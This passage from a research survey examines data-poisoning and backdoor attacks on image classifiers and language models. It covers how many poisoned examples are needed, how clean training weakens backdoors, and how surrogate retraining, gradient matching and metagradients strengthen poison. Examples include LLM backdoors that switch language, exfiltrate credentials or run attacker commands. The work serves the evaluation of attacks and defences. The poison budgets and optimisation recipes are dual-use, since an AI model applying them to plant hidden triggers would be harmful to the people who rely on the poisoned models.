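The required count therefore grows extremely slowly, in line with $\ln\ln n$. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when $n$ is 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, perhaps because the constants were rounded, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the number. The researchers also caution that many formulas could fit the same data. Their formula for pretraining does not include $n$.

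*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold for another finetuning backdoor, in which every poisoned response is just the word "Sure". About 50 poisoned examples were enough for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

### How tightly the poison is packed

Language models usually train on each pretraining document only once, so 250 poisoned documents scattered through a dataset produce about 250 exposures, whatever the dataset's size. The main experiment by Souly and colleagues therefore can't show whether an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant number of exposures to them.

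A smaller experiment started from a checkpoint halfway through the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and continued training on a mixture of clean and poisoned batches. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Each batch held 1,024 text sequences. In the poisoned batches, 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences were poisoned, and these batches came at every update, every second update or every fifth update.

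The number of poisoned sequences the model needed hardly depended on how often poisoned batches came, but it rose with the share of poison in each batch. The researchers suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on the poison before it learns the behaviour. A thousand poisoned sequences fill about ten batches at 10% density but only about two at 50%, so the model makes fewer updates on them at the higher density.

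The number of exposures needed is not constant either. When poison was packed more tightly into batches, the attack needed more poisoned sequences but slightly fewer updates. Extra poison in a batch therefore helps, but less than the same poison would in a separate batch. In another test, four batches containing only poison were enough for a high ASR, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

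The distinction between poisoned examples and exposures matters little when poison is scattered through a huge dataset, because two poisoned documents seldom land in the same batch. It matters more in finetuning experiments with a high poisoning rate. If half the examples are poisoned and a batch holds 32, almost every update already includes poison and counts as an exposure, so adding poison without adding updates adds almost no exposures.

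Exposures also differ in how much they change the model. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, and in the German experiment with 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 90 to 20. Timing therefore matters when the learning rate changes during training. Llama models learned the backdoor well from 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of finetuning if the learning rate was constant, but poison at the end had little effect if the rate fell steadily toward zero.

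### What clean training removes

A model can lose a backdoor if it is later trained on clean data. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining several poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 updates. Every model started with an ASR close to 100%, but the ASR declined at different speeds depending on how the poison had been packed. One model's ASR dropped faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 updates. Because they tested only three such mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind of packing makes a backdoor last longest.

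Clean finetuning had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's finetuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the ASR almost to zero. Examples that directly contradict the backdoor lower the ASR faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the ASR but did not eliminate the backdoor.

Two attacks with the same number of poisoned examples and the same number of exposures can have different results if one victim model trains on clean data afterwards. A budget in any unit is therefore incomplete unless it includes when in training the poisoned examples appear.

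### Why clean data sometimes matter

A simplified model shows when dilution should weaken a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier has a single weight $v$ for a trigger that never appears in clean data. Clean examples then give no reason to change $v$, and only poisoned examples raise it. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $\varepsilon = k/n$ the poisoning rate. On average, each update changes the weight as follows:

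$$v \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,v + \eta\,\varepsilon\,g$$

where $g$ is how strongly a poisoned example pushes the weight up. In reality $g$ shrinks as the model learns the backdoor, but treating it as constant keeps the algebra simple. Starting from zero, the weight after $T = en/b$ updates is

$$v_T = \frac{\varepsilon g}{\lambda}\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^{T}\right]$$

If training is short or the decay is weak, so that $\eta\lambda T$ is much smaller than 1, this is approximately

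$$v_T \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,g\,T = \frac{\eta\,g}{b}\,e\,k$$

The size of the dataset cancels out, leaving the poison count times the number of epochs. If training is long, the weight levels off at $\varepsilon g/\lambda$, which depends on the poisoning rate. In this model, clean data weaken the backdoor only by giving the weight more time to decay between exposures. In real networks, training on clean examples can also disturb the parameters that carry the backdoor, because the network uses the same parameters for many purposes.

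The attacker in such a model could also use a very strong trigger, which would increase both the update and the model's response to triggered inputs, so a handful of examples might be enough. This is consistent with the proof by Peinemann and colleagues that one example can be enough for linear models and two-layer networks. When one example is enough regardless of the dataset's size $n$, the required poisoning rate is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the dataset grows.

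Rate is the more natural unit when the attacker wants to do general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how randomly corrupted pretraining data affect a model's perplexity $P$ on clean text. The relative increase approximately follows a power law in the poisoning rate:

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

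Doubling the rate therefore multiplies the damage by $2^a$. But $a$ varies with model size and training length, so even here a 1% rate does not do the same damage to every model.

The biased comments that Graf and colleagues tested, which also had no trigger, had some effect at lower rates too. In the 65-million-parameter model, they shifted the preference by 3.0 points at 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. After clean finetuning, 1.8 points of the first shift and 5.5 points of the second remained. The effect grows gradually, with no sign of a threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. But for each model, the count rose with the rate, so we can't tell from this experiment which was responsible.

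### Tests on agents in 2026

The most thorough follow-up on finetuning supports the view that the count matters, but with a complication. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to upload the user's credentials to the attacker whenever the system date is in 2026. They finetuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, 161 times with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They considered a backdoor installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%.

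No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The researchers also report that success shows no steady trend when they group the runs by poisoning rate. That evidence is weaker, because success mostly rises with the rate and the one dip could be chance. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

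The ratio of poisoned to clean examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The ratio hardly affected the ASR, so an evaluator who measured only the ASR would miss this difference, which would be very important to a defender looking for odd behaviour.

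A constant count holds only for a given attack. About 50 examples taught Llama to answer "Sure", while the credential backdoor needed roughly 1,000. The number can also change with the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

The clearest limit on the 250-document result comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model on clean data in three stages to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program, but with 250 poisoned documents it never worked at any model size they tested. The table shows the results with 50,000 poisoned documents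 and a rare string of characters as the trigger. An attack counts as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | Rate | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

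Neither the count nor the rate alone explains the three results. If the count determined success, they should be similar, and if the rate did, the smallest model's should be the highest. But each row is a single training run, and results vary widely between runs. At a 0.1% rate, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Document length also differs between the two studies. The rates reported by Hu and colleagues imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents contain about 50,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. Length can't fully explain the different results, since 2,500 of the shorter documents contain about 500,000 tokens and still produced a success rate of at most 1.4%.

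The two studies are compatible, because one tested for gibberish straight after pretraining and the other tested for a specific command after a long period of clean training. The agents may never have learned the behaviour from 250 documents, or may have learned it and lost it. Souly and colleagues had left open whether complex behaviours need more poison and whether backdoors survive realistic later training.

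### Rankings that depend on the budget

Even with the same unit and dataset, the size of the budget can determine which attack is stronger. Carlini and Terzis compared placing the patch in the upper left corner of every poisoned image with placing it at random positions. With 75 poisoned images, the fixed position gave a similarity score of 2.5 and the random one a score near zero. Above about 300 images, random placement was much stronger. Carlini and Terzis had expected it to be worse at every budget, because a patch is harder for the model to recognise when its position varies.

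A test with only 75 poisoned images would favor the fixed corner and a test with 1,000 would favor the opposite, and each result would be correct for its own budget. The ranking of BadNets and SSBA also reversed between 1% and 5% on CIFAR-10. These reversals are easy to miss because many papers report a single budget, and a new attack's inventors will naturally choose one at which it does well.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by plotting ASR against the poison count for every attack. It also helps to report the smallest count at which each attack reaches a chosen ASR, since some attacks start working at low counts but never work very well. In the experiment with a fixed 1% rate, hidden-trigger backdoor reached an ASR of 50% with 50 poisoned images but never exceeded 62%. Clean-label backdoor had almost no effect until 300 images were poisoned and ended at 92%. Near such thresholds, the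 evaluator also needs several training runs per budget. With 2,000 poisoned examples and the same clean data, four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. Which examples the attacker poisons can matter just as much at these counts.

### Choosing a unit

A count is the right budget for an attacker who must spend effort or money on each poisoned example and doesn't know how much clean data the victim will add, such as someone posting comments or editing web pages. The case for a count is strongest when the trigger is rare in clean data, the poison is thinly scattered and the victim does little clean training afterwards. For text, the evaluator should report the number of tokens as well as documents.

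A percentage is better when the number of examples the attacker controls grows with the dataset. A contractor who writes 2% of a company's finetuning examples will write more if the company orders more, and the owner of several expired domains controls a fairly stable share of any dataset built from the same list of web addresses. Percentages also suit attacks that clean data directly counteracts, such as feature collision, and tests of whether a backdoor stays hidden.

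*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual limit of 5% or less on the poisoning rate assumes an attacker who can influence only a small part of the data. A malicious company that builds the model could poison all of the data, so neither a rate nor a count would really constrain it. In that case, high rates serve as a stress test for defences.

The number of exposures helps explain why the same poison set succeeds against one victim and fails against another, but it is seldom a sensible limit on the attacker. An outside attacker chooses how many examples to place, while the victim chooses the batch size and the number of epochs. Under a fixed exposure budget, the evaluator would have to give the attacker fewer examples whenever the victim trained for longer, a restriction no real attacker would face. The exception is an attacker who runs the training and can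 control how often poisoned examples appear in it.

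## How much regenerating the poisoned data helps

An attacker who can't place more poisoned examples may still be able to improve them by regenerating them over several rounds. Each round requires a training run but leaves the number of poisoned examples unchanged, so a comparison that equalises only that number can give one attack a large hidden advantage. The most direct evidence of the size of this advantage comes from Sleeper Agent, the attack by Souri and colleagues, which had an attack success rate on CIFAR-10 of 63% without retraining and 85% with four retrainings.

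### Why poison made on a clean model can fail

The hidden-trigger backdoor, which copies the features of patched images, shows the problem in a simple form. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, start with an image $t$ from the target class, such as an airplane, and an image $s$ from the class they want misclassified, such as a frog. They paste the trigger on the frog to get $\tau(s)$ and look for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

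$$\min_{z}\ \lVert \phi(z)-\phi(\tau(s))\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ again gives a network's internal features and $\epsilon$ is the pixel limit.

To make the backdoor work on new frog images, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisoned images together. At each of 5,000 iterations they sample new frog images, paste the trigger at random places, pair each frog image with the poisoned image whose features are closest, and adjust the poison slightly. The network that supplies $\phi$ stays fixed throughout, so none of these iterations is a regeneration round.

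This works only while the victim's features stay close to $\phi$. In one experiment, Saha and colleagues made the poison with features from an early part of the network, then let the victim retrain either the last layer or the last three. On two-class tasks, averaged over ten pairs of ImageNet classes, the victim misclassified about 50% of triggered images when it retrained one layer and 35% when it retrained three. They had predicted a drop, but its size is uncertain because results varied between pairs by more than this gap. A victim that trains from scratch has no fixed features for the attacker to target, which is probably why this attack failed in the benchmark's from-scratch test.

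The same problem affects attacks that target the victim's training steps instead of its features. Let $g_p(\theta)$ be the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned examples at parameters $\theta$, and $g_a(\theta)$ the gradient of the attacker's own loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. A training step of size $\alpha$ on the poisoned examples changes the attacker's loss by about

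$$-\alpha\ g_p(\theta)\cdot g_a(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the victim's ordinary training also advances the attacker's objective. But the victim takes thousands of steps, each at a different $\theta$, and the attacker needs the gradients to agree at most of them. Poison optimised against one cleanly trained model makes them agree well at a single $\theta$, which the victim may never come near. Successful poison makes this worse, because it moves the victim away from the parameters clean data would have produced.

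### Matching gradients once

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, accept this limitation and optimise the poison at one set of parameters anyway. Their attack has no trigger and targets a single photograph. They train a single model on clean data, freeze it, and adjust the poisoned images to minimise

$$1-\frac{g_p(\theta)\cdot g_a(\theta)}{\lVert g_p(\theta)\rVert\ \lVert g_a(\theta)\rVert}$$

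The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradient sizes change greatly during training. They run 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starting points and keep the poison with the best alignment.

They also prove that ordinary training brings the attacker's loss to a stationary point, where its gradient is zero, if the alignment stays above some fixed positive level from some point in training onward and the victim's steps are small enough. They describe the alignment condition as the strongest assumption in the proof, since the attack enforces alignment at only one $\theta$. In a test on ResNet-18, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout the victim's training.

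An attacker can also reduce the mismatch between surrogate and victim without retraining, by augmenting the poisoned images while optimising them. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, one-shot gradient matching succeeded every time when neither side used data augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used random crops and flips, and rose to 91.25% when the attacker used similar ones too. The tests covered only ten targets, with eight victims for each, but the differences are large. A one-shot baseline without this augmentation would make regeneration look more valuable than it is. Sleeper Agent uses the augmentation whether or not the attacker retrains.

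*Winter Soldier* (2025) later applied one-shot matching to text, using it to poison the pretraining data of language models. The method takes a pretrained model and a secret prompt with its response, then looks for a different text whose gradient points in the same direction. Because tokens are discrete, the attacker optimises probabilities over them and samples the poisoned text from those probabilities. Methods that select existing examples can have the same weakness, since several of the influence scores that Muhamed and colleagues tested use gradients from only one reference checkpoint.

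### Simulating a few training steps

A second response is to include some of the victim's training in the calculation. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate two training steps on data that includes the poison:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,\delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,\delta)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $\delta$ is the current changes to the poisoned images. The attack then computes how the attacker's loss at $\theta_2$ depends on each poisoned pixel by backpropagating through both steps, and revises the pixels to lower that loss.

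Poison made with one surrogate overfitted to that network at that epoch and failed on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore use 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each revision of the poison, every surrogate trains for one more epoch, and any that reaches the last epoch restarts from new random parameters. The poison therefore has to work at every stage and for many starting points. But the epochs between revisions use clean data, so each surrogate trains on the poison for only two steps at a time. As a result, MetaPoison doesn't account for how the poison would change a full training run.

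Huang and colleagues argue that simulating two steps works better than simulating many, because numerical errors build up over a long simulation and following the exact gradient from one starting point encourages overfitting. At a 1% budget, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials against victims trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and classes. It was the first clean-label attack on a single photograph to succeed against victims trained this way.

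Geiping and colleagues calculate that one MetaPoison attack takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, whereas optimising their own poison takes about as long as one epoch, after training the surrogate. In their comparison on ResNet-18, their one-shot matching succeeded 90.0% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. They trained the victim models with data augmentation, which MetaPoison leaves off by default, so the test may have favoured their method. Still, a gap this large shows that simulating the victim's training doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

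### Retraining between revisions

Sleeper Agent combines gradient matching with regeneration. (The later "Sleeper Agents" experiments, which *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates with Llama models, are separate work on language models.) The attacker chooses a trigger, a source class to misclassify and a target class, then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data for 40 epochs.
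2. Select the target-class images with the largest gradients, which are likely to influence training most. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 500.
3. Add a small random change to each.
4. Adjust the changes for 250 steps to align the gradients, keeping every pixel within 16/255 of its original value.
5. At regular intervals during those 250 steps, retrain the surrogate for 40 epochs on the full dataset with the current poison, then continue with the new parameters.

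The alignment objective has the same form as in *Witches' Brew*, with different losses. For $M$ poisoned images and $K$ training images from the source class, they are

$$L_p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad L_a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tau(x_j)),\,y_t\big)$$

The attacker's loss $L_a$ averages over many triggered images instead of one photograph, so the backdoor can work on images the attacker has never seen. The trigger never appears in the poisoned data.

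The number of optimisation steps stays at 250 however often the attacker retrains. Extra retraining gives the attacker more up-to-date surrogates but no extra steps for improving the poison, so the experiment isolates the effect of retraining fairly well.

Souri and colleagues control the number of retrainings with a retraining factor $T$, but the actual number can differ from $T$. Their printed algorithm retrains the surrogate whenever the step number is a multiple of $\lfloor 250/(T+1)\rfloor$, except at the final step. With $T=4$, it retrains every 50 steps, for a total of four times. With $T=2$, it retrains three times, at steps 83, 166 and 249, although the last retraining leaves only one step in which to use the new surrogate. With $T=8$, it retrains every 27 steps, for a total of nine times. The released code may handle the leftover steps differently, so anyone who uses it to reproduce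 the attack should log the actual number of retrainings.

### What the rounds add

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with 500 poisoned images and a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim. The training column counts 40 epochs for each surrogate's initial training and 40 for each retraining under the printed rule.

| Surrogates | Retraining factor $T$ | Retrainings | Total surrogate training | ASR | Standard error |
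|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 epochs | 63.49% | 6.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 160 epochs | 70.66% | 6.66 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 200 epochs | 85.27% | 5.90 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 400 epochs | 86.48% | 6.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 80 epochs | 64.70% | 5.65 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 160 epochs | 74.81% | 4.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 400 epochs | 87.40% | 6.23 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 800 epochs | 88.45% | 6.00 |

Souri and colleagues say the error figures in one of their tables are standard errors over 24 runs. The figures in the other tables are similar in size, so it is reasonable to read them the same way. If two settings have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and their runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between their results is $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, which is 8 to 9 points for most pairs in the table.

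By this measure, the 21.8-point gain from $T=0$ to $T=4$ is fairly clear, at 2.6 standard errors. The 7.2-point gain from $T=0$ to $T=2$ is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The 14.6-point gain from $T=2$ to $T=4$ could also be chance, though less easily. These figures overstate the uncertainty if every setting used the same class pairs, because some pairs are much harder than others.

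Two other experiments support the overall gain. When Souri and colleagues randomly chose which images to poison, instead of choosing them by gradient size, retraining raised the ASR from 33.95% to 59.42%, a gap of 3.5 standard errors. On ImageNet, with 500 poisoned images out of more than a million, the ASR was 22% without retraining and 44% with $T=2$, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain all three results.

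The apparent plateau after $T=4$ is much less certain. Souri and colleagues saw no considerable improvement beyond that point and chose $T=4$ because $T=8$ takes much longer. The measured gain from $T=4$ to $T=8$ is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 8.6. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 18, so we can't tell from them whether the results level off after $T=4$.

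Testing the plateau properly would take many more runs. A standard error of 5.9 points over 24 runs implies a standard deviation of about 29 points between runs. Detecting a five-point gain at two standard errors would therefore take about 270 independent runs per setting. Reusing the same class pairs would reduce that number.

At $T=4$, the mean ASR was 85% even though most trials exceeded 95%, so a few much weaker trials must have pulled it down. Retraining may mainly help attacks that would otherwise fail, or it may improve most of them a little. A plot of the individual runs could distinguish these cases, which the average cannot.

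Choosing the images by gradient size helped at least as much as retraining and needed no further training runs. Without retraining, it raised the ASR from 33.95% with random selection to 63.49%, a gain of about 30 points, compared with 25 for retraining alone. The two together reached 85.27%. If an evaluator allowed the new attack both improvements and an older one neither, both would inflate the new attack's apparent advantage.

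Souri and colleagues also checked the mechanism by measuring gradient alignment while the victim trained. Alignment was much better for poison made with both selection and retraining than for poison made with neither. This fits the explanation that retraining prepares the poison for the path the victim's training actually takes, but selection may account for some of the improvement because the comparison changed both at once.

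### An exchange rate between rounds and poisoned images

One way to express the value of retraining is to ask how many poisoned images it can replace. Let $A(k,T)$ be the ASR with $k$ poisoned images and retraining factor $T$. The equivalent count $k'$ for the attack without retraining is the solution of

$$A(k',\,4)=A(500,\,0)=63.49\%$$

Souri and colleagues varied the poison count at $T=4$:

| Poisoned images | 50 | 100 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
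|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at $T=4$ | 24.71% | 49.76% | 72.48% | 81.44% | 85.27% |

The answer lies between 100 and 250 images. Drawing a straight line between those two results gives

$$k'\approx 100+150\times\frac{63.49-49.76}{72.48-49.76}\approx 190$$

With four retrainings, about 190 poisoned images are therefore as effective as 500 without retraining, so each image has as much effect as about 2.6 images without it. If two equally good attacks used 500 images each but only one could retrain, the other would look as if it had been limited to about 190.

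This estimate is rough. Moving the 63.49% up or down by one standard error gives between 150 and 230 images, and moving it by two gives between 110 and 305. Errors in the $T=4$ results widen the range further. The assumed shape of the curve matters less, since interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 175 images.

ImageNet provides a cruder check. With $T=2$, 250 poisoned images gave an ASR of 27.33%, compared with 22% for 500 images without retraining. Retraining two or three times therefore helped roughly as much as doubling the budget there, and possibly more.

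An attacker who retrains can reach a similar ASR with fewer poisoned images or fainter changes to them. On CIFAR-10 with $T=4$, limiting pixel changes to 12/255 gave an ASR of 63.31%, almost the same as the attack without retraining at 16/255.

The rate of 2.6 applies to one attack at one point on the curve. Souri and colleagues tested the attack without retraining only at 500 images on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether a round helps more or less at 50 images, where the attack barely works. The curve also flattens near the top, so an attack that already succeeds 95% of the time has little ASR to gain from further rounds, though they might let it succeed as often with fewer images.

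Retraining a small image classifier four times is easy for most attackers, while placing 310 extra images may be impossible for someone with limited access to the dataset. Retraining is a greater burden on ImageNet, where each run takes 80 epochs on more than a million images.

### Retraining or more surrogates?

An attacker with spare computing power could instead train several surrogates on clean data and optimise the poison against all of them at once. Some of the apparent benefit of regeneration might come simply from training more models.

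An ensemble of four surrogates without retraining takes 160 epochs of training and reaches 74.81%. Under the printed rule, one surrogate with $T=2$ also takes 160 epochs and reaches 70.66%, which is slightly lower, but the gap is well within the noise. One surrogate with $T=4$ takes 200 epochs and reaches 85.27%, which is 10.5 points above the ensemble but only 1.5 standard errors. The ensemble also computes gradients for four models at every optimisation step, so the gap in total compute between it and $T=4$ is smaller than the gap in epochs.

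On these figures, about half of the 22-point gain from retraining could be achieved without training on the poison. Training on the poison plausibly explains the other half, but this is unproven. The results with both methods combined are more favourable to retraining. Adding it to two surrogates raised the ASR by 22.7 points, and adding it to four raised it by 13.6. If retraining only made up for having too few models, its benefit should shrink as the ensemble grows. The benefit may be shrinking here, but four surrogates are too few and the errors too large to tell.

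More surrogates are particularly useful when the victim has a different architecture. Poison from one ResNet-18 with $T=4$ had an ASR of 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11. Poison from four surrogates of other architectures, without retraining, had an ASR of 42% and 55% on the same victims. Souri and colleagues don't report results for one ResNet-18 without retraining, so it's unclear whether the retraining rounds helped on victims with other architectures, and they may even have fitted the poison more closely to ResNet-18.

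### Whether rival attacks got the same rounds

Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with two older clean-label attacks. All three used the same class pairs, 500 poisoned images and a pixel limit of 16/255.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 3.50% | 3.76% | 5.02% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2.78% | 3.50% | 4.70% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% |

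They ran the two older attacks by the procedures in their original papers, which do not include retraining on the poisoned data, so these attacks had no regeneration rounds. An evaluator could add such rounds. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker could retrain the network on the current poison, recompute the features and continue optimising.

This omission probably didn't change the ranking on ResNet-18. Even without retraining, Sleeper Agent reached 63.49% there, about 60 points above either rival. No published result suggests that a few rounds of retraining add that much to an attack that hardly works. The pixel limit was a more serious handicap for the clean-label backdoor, because Souri and colleagues made its normally visible patch much fainter to keep it within 16/255.

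The effect of retraining is less clear on the other two architectures, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) reran Sleeper Agent with one surrogate and no retraining. The attack success rate was 57.42% on ResNet-18, close to the original one-shot result, but only 15.00% on MobileNetV2 and 25.25% on VGG11. The last two are each about 61 points below the published results for the full attack. That gap can't be attributed entirely to retraining, because the studies used different code and training recipes. The poisoned ResNet-18 models in *Silent Killer* had a clean accuracy of about 84%, compared with 92% in the original. Still, without the extra surrogate training, Sleeper Agent's lead over the older attacks on MobileNetV2 shrinks from 72 points to about 11, so anyone ranking attacks on that network would need to give all of them the same chance to retrain.

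Lederer and colleagues instead aimed to show that a better trigger can replace retraining. Sleeper Agent uses an arbitrary coloured patch as its trigger, whereas Lederer and colleagues first optimised the patch to fool a surrogate model trained on clean data, then made the poison by one-shot gradient matching.

| Attack | Retraining | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent, rerun | No | 57.42% | 15.00% | 25.25% |
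| Sleeper Agent, published | Yes | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% |
| Silent Killer, optimised patch | No | 95.92% | 41.68% | 97.35% |

The optimised patch beat the retrained attack on two of the three architectures and lost by 34 points on the third. Some of its success may not come from the poison, because a patch designed to fool a clean model can also cause errors in unpoisoned victims. A fair comparison would measure the ASR of each trigger on a clean model. It would also need a rule on whether the attacker may choose the trigger, because choosing it helped as much here as several rounds of regeneration.

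Newer attacks differ even more in whether rounds make sense for them. *Checkerboard* (2026) computes its clean-label backdoor trigger from a formula, without any surrogate, data or optimisation, so there is nothing to regenerate. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a method that depends almost entirely on rounds. Its backdoor stays dormant until the victim makes the model unlearn certain training examples. Each round trains a surrogate, simulates the unlearning and uses both resulting models to revise the attack.

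*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, runs every backdoor attack with its released code and default hyperparameters, so only attacks whose defaults include retraining get it. This is a reasonable way to test a defence against attacks in the form people are likely to download. However, a ranking of the attacks based on these results would mix the quality of each idea with the amount of computing its authors chose to use.

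### Differentiating through the whole training run

All these methods are approximations. Differentiating through the victim's entire training had seemed intractable for deep networks until Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did it exactly for small image classifiers in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They call the result a metagradient, which is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training, such as the content of its data.

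The main obstacle had been memory, because working backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, and storing every state takes too much space. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recovers the others by rerunning short stretches of training. For $n$ training steps and a chosen number $k$, it stores roughly $k\log_k n$ states and needs the equivalent of $1+\log_k n$ training runs. With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 but needs the equivalent of four training runs instead of one. The backward calculation also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

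A second obstacle is that metagradients of standard training are often infinite or useless, because small changes to the data can change the outcome abruptly. Engstrom and colleagues therefore adjust the surrogate's architecture to make the outcome vary more smoothly. For example, they replace max pooling with average pooling and scale down the final layer's output.

They used the method to poison 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), aiming to lower the model's general accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Before each revision of the poison, they trained a new model from random parameters on reshuffled data containing the current version, so every optimisation step was a regeneration round. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Gradient Cancelling, the strongest earlier method, lowered it by less than one point under the same limits. The finished poison also worked on an ordinary network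 without the smoothing changes used during optimisation. It lowered that network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the original drop.

This result can't be compared with those for Sleeper Agent, because the attacker here could change the pixels by any amount, could change the labels, and knew the training set and recipe. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of using exact gradients from the effect of training a new model each time. That would require running the exact method against one fixed model, and gradient matching with a new model at every step.

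The method could still be applied to backdoors. The attacker would only have to replace the loss on ordinary validation images with the loss on triggered images. Engstrom and colleagues consider lowering general accuracy strictly harder than planting a backdoor. If they are right, the results of earlier attacks with zero to nine retrainings probably understate what an attacker with enough computing power could do, and an evaluator should not treat the apparent plateau at $T=4$ as a limit on regeneration in general.

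*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) applies a similar method to models that predict a number instead of a class. It differentiates through the training steps, revises both the inputs and the target values of the poisoned examples, and puts them back into the training data before the next revision.

Text is harder, because you can't change a word by a small amount. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, get around this by training a language model to write the examples. They train a target model on a batch of its texts, use metagradients to calculate how much each text helped or hurt the goal, and reward the writing model accordingly. They reset the target model to its starting point before the next batch. Giving each batch a single score would be simpler, but it would reveal little about which texts were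 useful.

Thrush and colleagues did not test a backdoor, but one of their goals required great precision. The finished texts had to make GPT-2, a small language model, change its weights in a pattern that forms a picture of the number 67. They trained writers with simulations of 1, 8 and 96 training steps, then tested each on a full run of 96. More steps gave somewhat better and more stable results, and only the writer trained on 96 produced a perfect picture. A difference in setup may explain why *MetaPoison* argues that two steps are enough. Thrush and colleagues always started from the same pretrained model, while Huang and colleagues had to prepare for victims with unknown random parameters, where a long simulation of one run is more likely to overfit.

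The simulation's optimiser mattered at least as much as its length. Writers succeeded when trained with simulations that used Adam but not with ones that used SGD, even when the final model trained with Adam. With a single step of SGD, the metagradient reduces to the product of two gradients, which is similar to the measure used in gradient matching. These results suggest that, at least for text, a more faithful simulation can find poison that the simpler measure misses.

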